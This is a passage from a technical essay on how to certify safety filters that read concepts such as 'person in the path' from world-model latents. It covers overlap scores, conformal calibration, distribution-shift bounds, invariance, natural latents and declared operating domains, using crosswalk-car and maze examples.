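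A linear readout of the cart's position from the ordinary encoders had a typical error of 14 centimetres, but a defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of track. In some of the most extreme pairs, the latents were almost the same although one cart was near the centre and the other was about 1.5 metres away. A small typical error is therefore little evidence that the worst-case error on a fiber is also small.

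Driving the cart would not have revealed the problem either, because it stayed on the track with all but one of the 60 encoders. Based on the estimated margins, none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept it there had any latent value that a certificate could count as safe, while 29 of the 30 other encoders had at least one. These estimates come from samples of the true state, so they can help engineers compare encoders but can't certify one. The encoders also received the physical state as input, which camera-based world models don't.

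### Cells and overlap

For a camera on a real street, nobody can list the states on a fiber or measure the safety of each one. Engineers usually have recordings in which each action is labeled "safe" or "hazard" according to what happened next. With these labels, the fiber defect is 1 whenever a single fiber contains both labels, so it would give almost every imperfect encoder the same score.

Recordings also rarely contain two frames with exactly the same latent, since latents are continuous. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents into clusters and similar actions into bins. A cell is one combination of a cluster and a bin. The overlap of a latent is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

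Overlap is the smallest share of safe examples that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it is to accept no recorded hazard. Let cell j contain a_j safe examples and b_j hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, including the a_j safe examples in it. The sum of a_j over these cells, divided by the total number of safe examples, is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches the minimum.

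In the crosswalk example, let the action be "drive on", which is a hazard when there is a person in the path. Grouping 1,000 training frames by z1 gives two cells:

| Cell | Hazards | Safe frames |
|---|---|---|
| Marking in view | 475 | 25 |
| No marking in view | 25 | 475 |

Both cells contain hazards, so every safe frame shares a cell with a hazardous one. The overlap is therefore 100%, the worst possible score, even though the latent scored 95% for accuracy. The car could avoid hitting anyone only by never driving. Unlike many of the earlier tests, this calculation needs no labels for crosswalk markings.

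If people appeared in exactly the frames with markings, however, one cell would contain only hazards and the other only safe frames, so the overlap would be 0. Like probe accuracy, overlap depends on the recordings. It can't reveal that a fiber mixes safe and unsafe states if the recordings contain only one kind of state from that fiber.

Overlap can also be too harsh. A latent that detects people perfectly has an overlap of 0, but mislabeling a single empty road as "person" would raise it to 100%. Overlap also doesn't measure how many hazards are in the mixed cells. If the crosswalk car is allowed to miss 5% of people, it only has to refuse the marked cell, which contains 5% of the safe frames.

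The overlap also depends on the number of cells. If the cells are very large, almost every safe example shares one with a hazard, and if each cell holds one example, the overlap is always 0. Scores for two encoders are therefore comparable only if their cells are about equally fine.

### Conformal calibration

A usable filter has to accept a small rate of misses, and conformal calibration is a way to control that rate. The filter gives each proposed action a score s, such as its predicted probability of a hazard, and refuses the action if s is at least some threshold τ. To choose τ for a tolerated miss rate δ, engineers collect n hazards that they haven't used for training, compute their scores and sort them. They set τ to the k-th smallest score, where

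k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The guarantee is then

P(the filter accepts the action | the action is a hazard) ≤ δ

The proof relies on ranks. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains it for a general score. Suppose the n calibration hazards and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Without ties, the new hazard is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most δ. Ties don't increase this probability.

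For the threshold to exist, k has to be at least 1, so

n ≥ 1/δ − 1

A miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 calibration hazards, and a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. Reliability of 99% over 1,000 consecutive steps would need a miss rate of roughly one in 100,000, which requires at least 99,999 hazards. Successive frames of one near-collision don't count as independent examples.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate of one finished filter can be higher. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this miss rate for continuous scores. With 999 calibration hazards and δ = 0.1%, there is a 14% chance that the filter misses more than 0.2% of hazards. Being 95% sure that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 calibration hazards.

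The choice of calibration examples also matters. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a two-armed robot's failure detector, whose threshold is based only on normal runs. This limits false alarms but gives no bound on the share of failures the detector misses.

The guarantee on missed hazards holds for any latent and any score, even useless ones, provided engineers fix both before they look at the calibration hazards. But a poor latent makes the filter refuse more safe actions. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues calibrated their filters for a miss rate of 12%. The filter with touch sensors could accept actions with a predicted spill probability of up to 24%, but the camera-only filter had to stop the robot at 2%.

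### Three ways to train the encoder

Mootz and colleagues compared the overlap and the refusals of three encoder designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block is placed at random. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and speed. A hazard is any action that brings the ball into contact with a wall or the block, either while the action lasts or while the ball brakes afterwards. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

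The first design trains a world model without safety labels and puts a classifier on its latent. The second adds the prediction of safety labels to the world model's training, so the planner and the filter share a latent. The third leaves the world model as it is and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only the safety labels. All three filters were calibrated for a miss rate of 2%:

| Measure | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
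|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The filters missed about the same share of all hazards, as the calibration is meant to ensure, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions. This design also scored far better on overlap when the cells were coarser or finer. The overlap scores did not predict the exact refusal rates, because the trained classifiers can give different outputs within a cell.

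The filter on the ordinary world model met its target for the overall miss rate, although it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Many hazards involve walls, which the filter can often anticipate from the ball's position and speed. Conformal calibration guarantees only the average miss rate over the kinds of hazard in the calibration set, so a specification about people should be calibrated on hazards that involve people.

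To test whether the latents represented the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. In the ordinary world model, the two latents in a pair were almost identical, and the filter always made the same decision for both scenes. The block was visible in the images, so the encoder had dropped it. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs, compared with 10% for the world model trained with safety labels. Training a world model with safety labels evidently doesn't ensure that its latent keeps the information those labels depend on.

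Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all runs ended in a collision. With a filter on the separate encoder's latent, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7%. The filters on the other two latents reduced collisions further, but they stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

These results come from one maze and one world model. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on the true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the latent lacks information.

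### When calibration no longer applies

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that new hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards. Suppose the crosswalk car uses z1 as its score, with 1,000 people on the training roads as calibration hazards. About 50 of them are away from any markings and have a score of 0. For a miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 20th smallest score, which is 0, so the car does not drive at all. For a miss rate of 10%, it is the 100th smallest score, which is 1, so the car stops only at markings. It then misses 5% of people on the training roads, which is within the guarantee, but misses everyone on a road with no markings.

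*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how much the damage from distribution shift varied across eight classification tasks from supply-chain records. Lee calibrated sets of predictions to contain the right answer 90% of the time, using data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the right answer, fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

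Statistical tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. A monitor that only detects changed conditions may therefore be a poor way to tell whether a particular readout still works. Coverage tended to fall most when the model relied heavily on one input feature, although one such model lost almost none.

The study of the two-armed robot lists wear, sensor drift and different operators among the reasons its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a safety margin changes how the robots behave, which can change the distribution of the scores used to set the margin.

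The maze experiment also has a version of this problem, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions. A planner using a latent that omits the block may propose a push straight into the block much more often than a random policy would. They leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions to future work.

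## What could extend a measured score to untested conditions

A measured error rate describes the distribution that the test data came from. Applying it to untested conditions requires an assumption about how those conditions relate to the tested ones. Engineers might assume that no kind of situation becomes much more frequent, that some relation between the latent and the concept holds everywhere, or that any good model of the world has to contain the concept. They can also avoid such an assumption by keeping the system out of untested conditions, but they then rely on a check to detect those conditions, and the check makes errors too.

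### When no case becomes much more frequent

As before, P is the distribution of the test data and Q the one met in use. Suppose that no case is more than B times as frequent in use as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x. Adding up the cases that the readout r gets wrong gives

err_Q(r) = Σ Q(x) over wrong x ≤ B · Σ P(x) over wrong x = B · err_P(r)

The error therefore grows by a factor of at most B. This bounded-shift claim requires no knowledge of the latent or of what caused the change. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes the simplest way to use it, which is to certify an error below α/B before the shift so that the error stays below α afterward.

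The crosswalk latent z1 meets this bound exactly, because the frames that become more frequent are the ones it gets wrong. In a town where people and markings are unrelated, frames with people but no markings rise from 2.5% to 25% of the total, and so do frames with markings but no people. The other two kinds of frame become rarer, so B is 10, and the error rises from 5% to 50%. With the correlation reversed, B is 19 and the error is 95%.

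A limit on the miss rate needs its own B, computed only from frames with people. On the road with no markings and people in 2% of frames, no kind of frame is more than about 2.1 times as frequent as in training, so the total error can't exceed about 10%. But people away from markings go from 5% of all people in training to 100% on this road. B among people is therefore 20, which allows the miss rate to rise from 5% to 100%, as it does here.

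New kinds of scene make B infinite, since P(x) is zero for anything that testing could never have produced. A single snowy frame in a million is enough if P contains no snow. One can put such scenes in a separate term. If they make up a share η of Q, and B limits the increase for everything else, then

err_Q(r) ≤ η + B · err_P(r)

This is only useful if somebody can limit η. B is also hard to determine in practice, because almost every camera frame is unique and nobody can count how often each one occurs. Engineers have to sort frames into groups, such as "person, no markings, daylight", and assume that the frames within each group look the same as before.

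B is probably above 1 even when people try to keep the conditions the same. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. The error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100% on the new sets, so by the inequality above, B was at least 1.5 to 2.

### How many samples this takes

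If a readout's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So n samples without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose the specification tolerates one error in 10,000 and B is 10. The engineers must show an error rate below one in 100,000 on the test distribution, which takes about 300,000 independent labelled samples with no errors. If they find one error, they need about 474,000 samples.

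To set a limit on misses, the engineers need 300,000 samples that each contain a person in the path. If a person is in the path in one frame out of 1,000, they have to collect 300 million independent frames. The labels also need to be more reliable than the readout. Human raters who are wrong 13% of the time, as in the crowd-sourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, would produce about 39,000 apparent errors in those 300,000 samples.

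### Limits on the average change

A limit on the largest ratio can be too strict if only a few cases change a lot. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test population, with everything else the same. B is about 21, although the change affects only 1% of cases. If the tolerated error is 5%, Pournaderi's bound divides the effective size of the calibration set by 5.2, compared with 21 in the worst case. This advantage disappears for tolerances below 1%, because the subgroup alone could then contain all of the tolerated errors.

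Distributionally robust methods protect against every distribution within a stated distance of P. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) covers both limits on the ratio and limits on an average distance. One such distance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average under P of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)². If the error under P is ε, then

err_Q(r) ≤ ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε))

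For the town where people and markings are unrelated, χ² is about 4.26, and the bound is again exactly 50%.

Cauchois and colleagues apply this idea to a trained model. They raise the threshold for its sets of predicted labels until the sets contain the correct label often enough, up to a small correction, for every distribution within the chosen distance.

However, a bound based on an average distance protects poorly against rare errors. The shift in Pournaderi's example has a χ² of only 0.2, but the formula would allow an error rate of one in 100,000 to grow to about one in 700. The bound based on B = 21 would allow it to grow to about one in 4,800.

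Other common distances are worse. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence or in Wasserstein distance (how far probability must move to turn one into the other) and still differ greatly in their rare cases. The proof mixes a few much worse outcomes into an otherwise unchanged distribution. Its formulas allow both distances to stay below 0.003 while the level exceeded once in 10,000 cases rises from 9.2 to over 14.

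Someone also has to choose the distance. Cauchois and colleagues call this a longstanding problem and describe their own method for estimating plausible shifts as heuristic. Any estimate from past changes assumes that the next change will be similar in size.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Engineers who know how Q differs from P can correct for the difference. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this for conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the scores of past cases. They give each calibration case a weight

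w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

where x is now the input the model receives, and take the threshold from the weighted scores. They tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with intervals meant to contain the right value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%.

They had created the shift themselves, so they knew the weights. In practice, one would have to estimate the weights from many unlabelled inputs collected under the new conditions, so the method can't be used for conditions where no one has collected inputs. It also assumes that every input possible under Q is possible under P, and that the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. A more recent variant, *KMM-CP* (2026), makes the same assumptions.

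The assumption about labels is doubtful for people the camera can't see. The parked van in a given picture is more likely to be hiding a child if the picture was taken near a school than on an industrial estate, and reweighting the pictures can't correct for that. Cauchois and colleagues similarly object that shifts of this restricted kind are no more plausible than others when there are unobserved factors.

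Reweighting also uses up data. A common estimate of how many unweighted cases the weighted ones are worth is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose the crosswalk car has a calibration set of 1,000 people, 50 of them away from markings, and is moving to a town where half of the people are away from markings. Each of those 50 gets a weight of 10 and the others about 0.53, which reduces the effective sample size to about 190. For a miss rate of 10%, the weighted threshold is 0, so the car never drives. Weighting restores the guarantee but doesn't make z1 any better at detecting people.

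### When a planner chooses the cases

A planner changes the distribution by searching. If it draws N candidate plans from the tested distribution and picks one, it can pick a given kind of plan only if at least one candidate is of that kind. Searching therefore makes no kind of plan more than N times as frequent, so B is at most N. With 1,000 candidates, guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in 10,000 for the chosen plan requires an error rate of at most one in 10 million for the candidates.

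*Skill-JEPA* (2026) derives a bound on a world model's prediction error for a planner's first candidates. The bound is the sum of the model's error on its training skills and an allowance for how far the candidates' distribution differs from that of those skills. It covers a single prediction step. Many planners then shift the search towards the best candidates, draw new ones and repeat, and the bound doesn't directly apply to these later rounds.

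### Relations that hold in every environment

Invariance is a premise about the concept itself. Let φ(z) be the part of the latent that a readout uses. The strong form is that the distribution

P_e(φ(z) | c)

is the same in every environment e, including those nobody has visited. The readout's miss rate would then be the same everywhere, and measuring it in one city would be enough. This would license far more than a limit on B.

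A weaker form requires only that P_e(c | φ(z)) stays the same, so that a given value of φ(z) implies the same probabilities for c in every city. The best readout then remains the best, but its error can rise if ambiguous values of φ(z) become more common, for example in fog.

Either form would be very useful if researchers could establish it from the environments they have. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments this takes in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, each label produces some features whose distribution is the same in every environment and others whose relation to the label depends on the environment. The observation is a function of both kinds of features, and they assume unlimited data from each environment. They study invariant risk minimization (IRM), which aims to find features on which the same classifier is best in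 every environment.

If the observation is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more environments than changeable features. With fewer environments, the classifier that best meets IRM's criterion relies on changeable features and has a lower training error than the right classifier.

A combination of changeable features can look invariant when it is tested in only two cities. Suppose crosswalk markings predict the presence of people well in Phoenix and less well in Oslo, while traffic lights do the opposite. The sum of the two can then predict people equally well in both cities. A third city where both are weak predictors would show that the sum is not invariant. Each new city adds an equation that such a combination has to satisfy, but each new feature adds an unknown, and street scenes have an enormous number of features that might correlate with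 the presence of people.

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that agrees with the right one on nearly all of the training data and has an IRM penalty close to zero. In an environment sufficiently different from the training ones, it uses the changeable features instead, and if their correlation with the label reverses, its accuracy is close to zero. Training environments that roughly cover all possible ones would rule this out, but then ordinary training should do about as well. The theorem doesn't show that training tends to find such a classifier, only that one exists, but a good score in the training environments can't exclude it.

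Other results are more encouraging, though each depends on its own assumptions. The theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) needs a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation, but two were often enough in the paper's experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple example in which two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictor, but the practical version of IRM fails to find it. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) calls the number of environments a method needs its "environment complexity". *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) reduces it to a logarithmic number under its own model of the data. It also cites a proof that generalising beyond mixtures of the training environments is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

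A more modest option is to test a random sample of environments. If engineers pick k cities at random and the readout meets its limit in all of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 3/k of cities. With 60 cities that bound is 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. This requires no theory of invariance, but the result applies only to the cities that could have been picked, as they were when tested.

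### Artificial examples and the moonrise problem

Engineers could also generate the missing environments in a simulator, but John Wentworth's post *The Moonrise Problem* explains why this may not help. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not taken into account. Proving the software correct would not have prevented the alarm, because engineers who forget the moon when they write the program will also forget it when they write the specification. Wentworth argues that artificial training data has the same problem, because the people who create it leave out the same conditions they failed to think of before.

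A simulator with adjustable people and crosswalks can separate the two. But it won't contain nuisance features that nobody thought of, so it can make B finite only for changes that someone has listed.

Wentworth proposes starting from a model that has learned to predict real data well, even in new situations, and finding the latent it already uses for the concept. One would then try to prove that the latent has two properties. The first is that it reflects a real pattern, which any better model would also have to reproduce. The second is that many different systems, ideally including the human brain, would represent it as a separate variable. He presents these as candidate properties and is unsure whether they are sufficient.

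### Latents that two models must share

The most developed mathematics of this kind comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents to do so. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
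- **Redundancy.** Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which one can measure in either of two distant parts of the container. Given the temperature, the details of one part provide almost no further information about the other.

If Alice's latent A is redundant and Bob's latent B′ mediates, then B′ determines A. Both conditions can also hold approximately. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once B′ is known, and ε_red the largest uncertainty about A that remains after seeing only one of them. Then

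H(A | B′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof along these lines. Given B′, seeing X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about A. The rest of H(A | B′) is information that A and X₁ share. Since X₂ also determines A up to ε_red, this shared information is at most what X₁ and X₂ share, plus another ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent mediates and this guarantee holds for every latent Bob might use, her latent must be natural.

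The theorem applies to the crosswalk car if two cameras both show clearly whether a person is in the path, because c is then redundant. z1 leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about people, so the cameras still share at least that much information once z1 is known. This means z1 fails the mediation condition, which one could in principle discover without labels for people or markings. If an encoder's latents account for everything the cameras share, they must contain the information about whether a person is in the path.

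The theorem shows that some function of the mediating latent gives c, but it does not identify that function, and the mediating latent is usually the whole latent vector. "Crosswalk marking" is just as redundant between the cameras, so it is also a function of that vector, and an engineer can still confuse it with c.

The approximation also has to be very good. For a yes-or-no concept, the best readout's error is at most half of the remaining uncertainty in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often. The coin's bias determines this to within 0.12 bits, so the error could be as high as 6%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in 10,000 would require a total uncertainty of no more than 0.0002 bits. Measuring so little shared information between two video streams would be very hard.

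Another problem is that Alice and Bob have to make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with a counterexample that approximate agreement is not enough. One agent is nearly certain that a channel copies a million bits perfectly, and the other is nearly certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, so their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. But one agent's natural latent contains all million bits and the other's contains none. The post also gives a particular way of constructing latents that tolerates small disagreements, though it calls the bound mediocre.

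The theorem above needs latents that the observations determine. In August 2026, *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presented a computer-checked proof that such a latent exists whenever a partly random one does. The total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound that later contributions reduced to 96. At 96, a total error of 0.001 bits could still become almost 0.1 bits.

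*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent remains approximately natural as the proportions of environments in a mixture change, it is approximately natural in each environment. For a driving model, one could vary the proportions of footage from Phoenix and Oslo, but the result wouldn't cover a city that isn't in the mixture.

A safety specification most needs proof that "person in the path" meets the conditions, but nobody has shown this. A person hidden from both cameras violates redundancy, and people and driving models don't make the same predictions about streets. Even if the latent matched the human concept perfectly, the concept could stop making sense. Wentworth gives the example of a world where cars and trucks form distinct clusters until somebody starts building every kind of vehicle in between. He argues that a system could in principle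 detect that the old pattern no longer holds and call in a human.

### A declared operating domain

Developers of automated vehicles already limit each system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they claim it is safe, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a vehicle in use has to keep determining whether the conditions it was validated under still hold, and that the world model often doesn't represent these conditions.

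Let D be the declared domain. A runtime check accepts or rejects each situation, and if it rejects one, a backup takes over. The readout then causes an unhandled error only if the check accepts the situation and the readout is wrong, so

Q(accepted, wrong) ≤ Q(inside D, wrong) + Q(outside D, accepted)

A measured score can help with the first term, because engineers can choose D so that B is finite inside it. The second term is the new-scene term η, restricted to scenes that pass the check.

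This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose 1% of situations are snowy and snow is outside the domain. To keep the second term below one in 20,000, the check may miss at most 0.5% of snowy situations. By the rule of three, 600 independent snowy situations without a miss would support this, compared with the 300,000 samples needed earlier. But the calculation works only for conditions that somebody can collect samples of, which excludes conditions nobody has foreseen.

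The domain description also has to include what the readout depends on. The crosswalk car could operate only in dry weather, in daylight and below 50 km/h, pass every check and still miss every person away from a crosswalk marking. If its domain were "crosswalk marking in view", z1 would never miss a person, but only because it would always be on, which would also keep the car from ever moving.

Checks are most convincing when they measure the condition directly. A speedometer reading or a map position has a small, well-understood error, while detecting "unusual traffic" would need another learned classifier. General tests for whether the data has changed are a weak substitute. In Lee's supply-chain study, they hardly predicted how much coverage would fall.

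*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes this approach furthest. In the stricter of the two views it describes, nobody can give strong assurance that learned perception is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest simple guards that each work in a very small domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Such an emergency brake can use radar and a model of vehicle dynamics, so it doesn't need to recognise people.

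Such a guard may brake for no good reason, brake too hard or cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add a learned safety system that reacts earlier and more gently to make emergency braking rarer, while the simple guard provides the assurance. If there are several guards for different domains, the system also needs a selector to choose between them. They expect the selector to need machine learning, but think its task is simple enough for less strict evidence to be adequate. That seems reasonable for telling a highway from a city street, but less so for a domain whose boundary depends on the concept in question, such as "roads where people cross only at the markings", because checking that boundary would require a reliable detector of people.
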